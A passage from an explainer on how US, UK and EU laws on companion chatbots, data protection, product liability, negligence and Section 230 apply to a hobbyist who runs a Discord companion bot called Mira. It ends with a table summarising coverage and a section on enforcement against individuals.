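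It is unclear whether Mira counts as a companion chatbot platform. The law defines a platform only as one that lets users engage with companion chatbots, so the platform could be Mira, Discord or both. A companion chatbot must also be able to meet social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The first version of Mira, which remembered everyone and acted as if it missed them, plainly qualified. The rewritten version stores no memories, so its owner could argue that it does not qualify, but members may still come back every day to a character they regard as a friend.

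The protection for minors applies only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, and Discord does not show Mira's owner anyone's verified age. An owner who reads a message saying "I'm 14" would probably know, but one who never opens the log might not. The rule on sexual content covers only explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a text bot could flirt with a fourteen-year-old for months without breaking it.

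California has since gone further with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. It requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Mira's owner could not realistically check 300 people's ages, and should not want to store their identity documents, so protecting everyone as a minor is the obvious choice. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, unless they set another date. The same package of bills also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

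Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke SB 243 can sue. They can ask for a court order, their lawyer's fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each missing break reminder as a separate violation, 50 missed reminders would come to $50,000. An owner in Ireland might dispute a Californian court's power over them, but would have to pay a lawyer to do so.

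### Other states and Congress

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The laws have much in common, including notices that the user is talking to an AI, protections for minors, crisis plans, and bans on bots falsely presented as offering licensed professional services. A hobbyist's "therapist" character could therefore cause legal trouble even if it is never romantic with users.

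According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's definition of an AI companion refers to a bot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, and California's does not. The rewritten Mira does neither, so its owner has a better argument in New York than in California that the law doesn't cover it. If New York's law does apply, the owner must make sure Mira tells both adults and minors that it is an AI at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm.

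A hobbyist with members across the United States cannot realistically compare twelve definitions. It would be simpler to follow the strictest common rules everywhere, which mostly means telling everyone that Mira is an AI, providing crisis hotline numbers and treating every member as a possible minor.

Congress could replace these laws with a single national rule or make them stricter. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in October 2025, would have banned AI companions for minors and required notices for everyone else. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. He also called for a legislative proposal that would override them but leave state child-safety laws alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so this one does not permit Mira's owner to ignore SB 243.

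### Where the UK's Online Safety Act applies

The UK's Online Safety Act mostly regulates services where users can encounter each other's content, and its paperwork led some volunteers to close their forums. When a bot runs on Discord, Discord provides that service. The Act treats posts by a user's bot much like the user's own posts, so Discord has duties over Mira's replies, and Mira's owner does not become a regulated provider merely by running the bot.

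The answer could change if Mira moved to the owner's own website. In November 2024 Ofcom said that a site falls under the Act if its users can share chatbots they have made, or talk to a chatbot together in a group. A tool that searches several websites can count as a search service. A site where each visitor talks privately to Mira, with no searching or sharing, could fall outside both categories. The Act's separate age-check rules for sites that publish their own pornography do not cover text-only content.

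A group chat that everyone can see therefore brings more duties than a private conversation with a teenager, even though the private one is harder to supervise. In February 2026 the government announced that it would apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, so a hobbyist with British users should check the current rules before assuming that private chats carry fewer duties.

### The log on the owner's disk

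Data protection law may be the most demanding law for Mira's owner, though it isn't specific to AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to people as well as companies, and Britain has kept a similar law. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but that exemption may not cover a hobby like this one.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover information published on the internet for anyone to see. In 2014 it ruled that the exemption did not cover František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public street.

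A court would probably decide that Mira's log of what 300 members say is not a purely household activity, because, like Ryneš's camera, it records people outside the owner's household. Lindqvist's case is not an exact match, since Mira's log is not on a public web page.

The owner would then need a lawful reason to keep the log and would have to tell members about it. Members could ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, have it deleted. The owner would have to report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A log of flagged messages would also contain a lot of information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. This information has extra protection, and usually the simplest way for a hobbyist to store it lawfully is with the person's explicit consent.

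American privacy law requires less of Mira's owner because the main federal law on children's data covers commercial services, and California's general privacy law covers businesses above certain sizes.

The laws on chatbots also conflict with the laws on privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a duty to detect suicidal thoughts may lead operators to monitor conversations and keep sensitive records. Mira's owner can avoid much of this conflict by having the front end send a crisis message and add one to a counter without storing what the member wrote. The GDPR would still apply without a log, because the software processes each message to answer it, but far less data could leak.

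### When an injured person sues

The EU has also changed its law on defective products. According to the European Commission, the old rules from 1985 made producers pay for physical or material damage from a defect even if they were not at fault, provided the injured person proved the damage, the defect and the link between them. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and it also covers medically recognised harm to mental health.

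The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who publishes a front end on GitHub as a hobby should not be liable under it. If a company builds that front end into a product, the company is liable for the front end's defects. The open-source exemption may not cover Mira, which is a running service and may have parts without an open-source licence. But Mira's owner has a broader defence, because the directive covers only products supplied or put to use commercially.

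Accepting donations could weaken this defence, and so could collecting personal data. According to the directive's preamble, supplying open-source software in exchange for personal data can be commercial if the supplier uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. An owner who saved members' chats to train a better Mira might therefore have trouble showing that the bot was purely a hobby.

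An owner not covered by the directive could still be liable under a country's ordinary law on carelessness, which in the United States is the law of negligence. The injured person has to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm the law recognises. American courts generally expect the same care from a beginner as from anyone else, though they usually judge a child by what a reasonable child of the same age would do.

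Each step would be contested. Old chatbot logs make it easier to argue that sexual advances from users were foreseeable, and an owner who ignored a complaint would be in a much worse position than one who acted on it. Causation is harder to prove because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with some exceptions. Courts also often limit claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

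The leading American case involved a company. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue, including negligence and product liability, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final judgment on who is responsible for what a chatbot says.

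Website owners in the United States can often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act when someone sues them over other people's posts. It protects them only from liability for information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Mira's replies come from a program that the owner set up and prompted, so the owner seems at least partly responsible for developing them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond what the section protects.

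Mira's owner could reply that the words came from the model's developer or from the user's prompt. That argument is stronger for a bot that repeats a user's exact words than for one that invents an insult. Discord is in a stronger position because Mira's owner is another information provider. Section 230 could therefore protect the large company while leaving the hobbyist to defend against the claim.

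### Mira under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the rewritten Mira, which runs on Discord, earns no money and stores no memories. Its owner does keep flagged messages for two weeks.

| Law | Does it cover Mira's owner? | Why | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployer's duties | Probably not covered | The use is personal and non-professional | Regular income from the bot |
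| EU AI Act, duty to say that Mira is an AI | Unclear; safer to assume yes | The owner built and named the system, but may not have put it into service in the legal sense | A court ruling, or Commission guidance on unpaid individuals |
| EU AI Act, duty to mark text | Unclear | It depends on the same definition of a provider | The same |
| California's SB 243 | Unclear | Any person can be an operator, but "platform" is vague and Mira has no memory | Adding memory, or running a separate website |
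| New York's companion law | Unclear, less likely | Its definition refers to stored history and unprompted messages | Adding either feature |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not covered as a provider | Discord runs the service | A website with group chats or shared characters |
| GDPR | Probably covered | The log records people outside the household | Keeping no log would reduce the duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably not covered | There is no commercial activity | Selling access, or collecting chats as training data |
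| US negligence law | Covered in principle | Anyone can owe a duty of care | The facts of the injury and what the owner knew |
| Section 230 | Probably no protection | The owner helped to create the replies | A reply that only repeats someone else's words |

### Enforcement against individuals

No regulator or injured user appears to have taken a hobbyist to court over a chatbot built on a downloaded model. The Dutch police's inquiry into Jeffry van der Goot's Twitter bot seems to have ended when he took the bot down. But authorities do sometimes pursue private individuals over what they do with a computer or camera at home, as in Lindqvist and Ryneš. Both cases concerned other people's personal data, which is another reason for Mira's owner to take the log seriously.

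The AI Act's transparency duties have applied for four months. National market surveillance authorities enforce them, on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For a small business, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. An unpaid individual might not count as a business, so on a literal reading the owner of a Discord bot could face a higher maximum fine than a small company.

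Such a fine would be absurd, and the Act requires penalties to be proportionate. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how much the person cooperated. An owner who forgot a notice and added it when asked would have little to fear. An authority with a limited budget would also have more reason to investigate a companion app with millions of users than a server with 300 members.

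California relies on private lawsuits as well as officials for enforcement, so a hobbyist there cannot count on a regulator's discretion for protection. The right to recover lawyers' fees makes a small claim more worthwhile, but a lawyer will also consider whether the owner can pay. Many injured users would have trouble finding the owner. A court can order Discord or an internet provider to reveal who holds an account, but this takes time and the account details may be false.

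Owners who publish their real name and contact address are the easiest to sue, but they are also the most likely to receive complaints directly, while there is still time to correct the bot and apologise.
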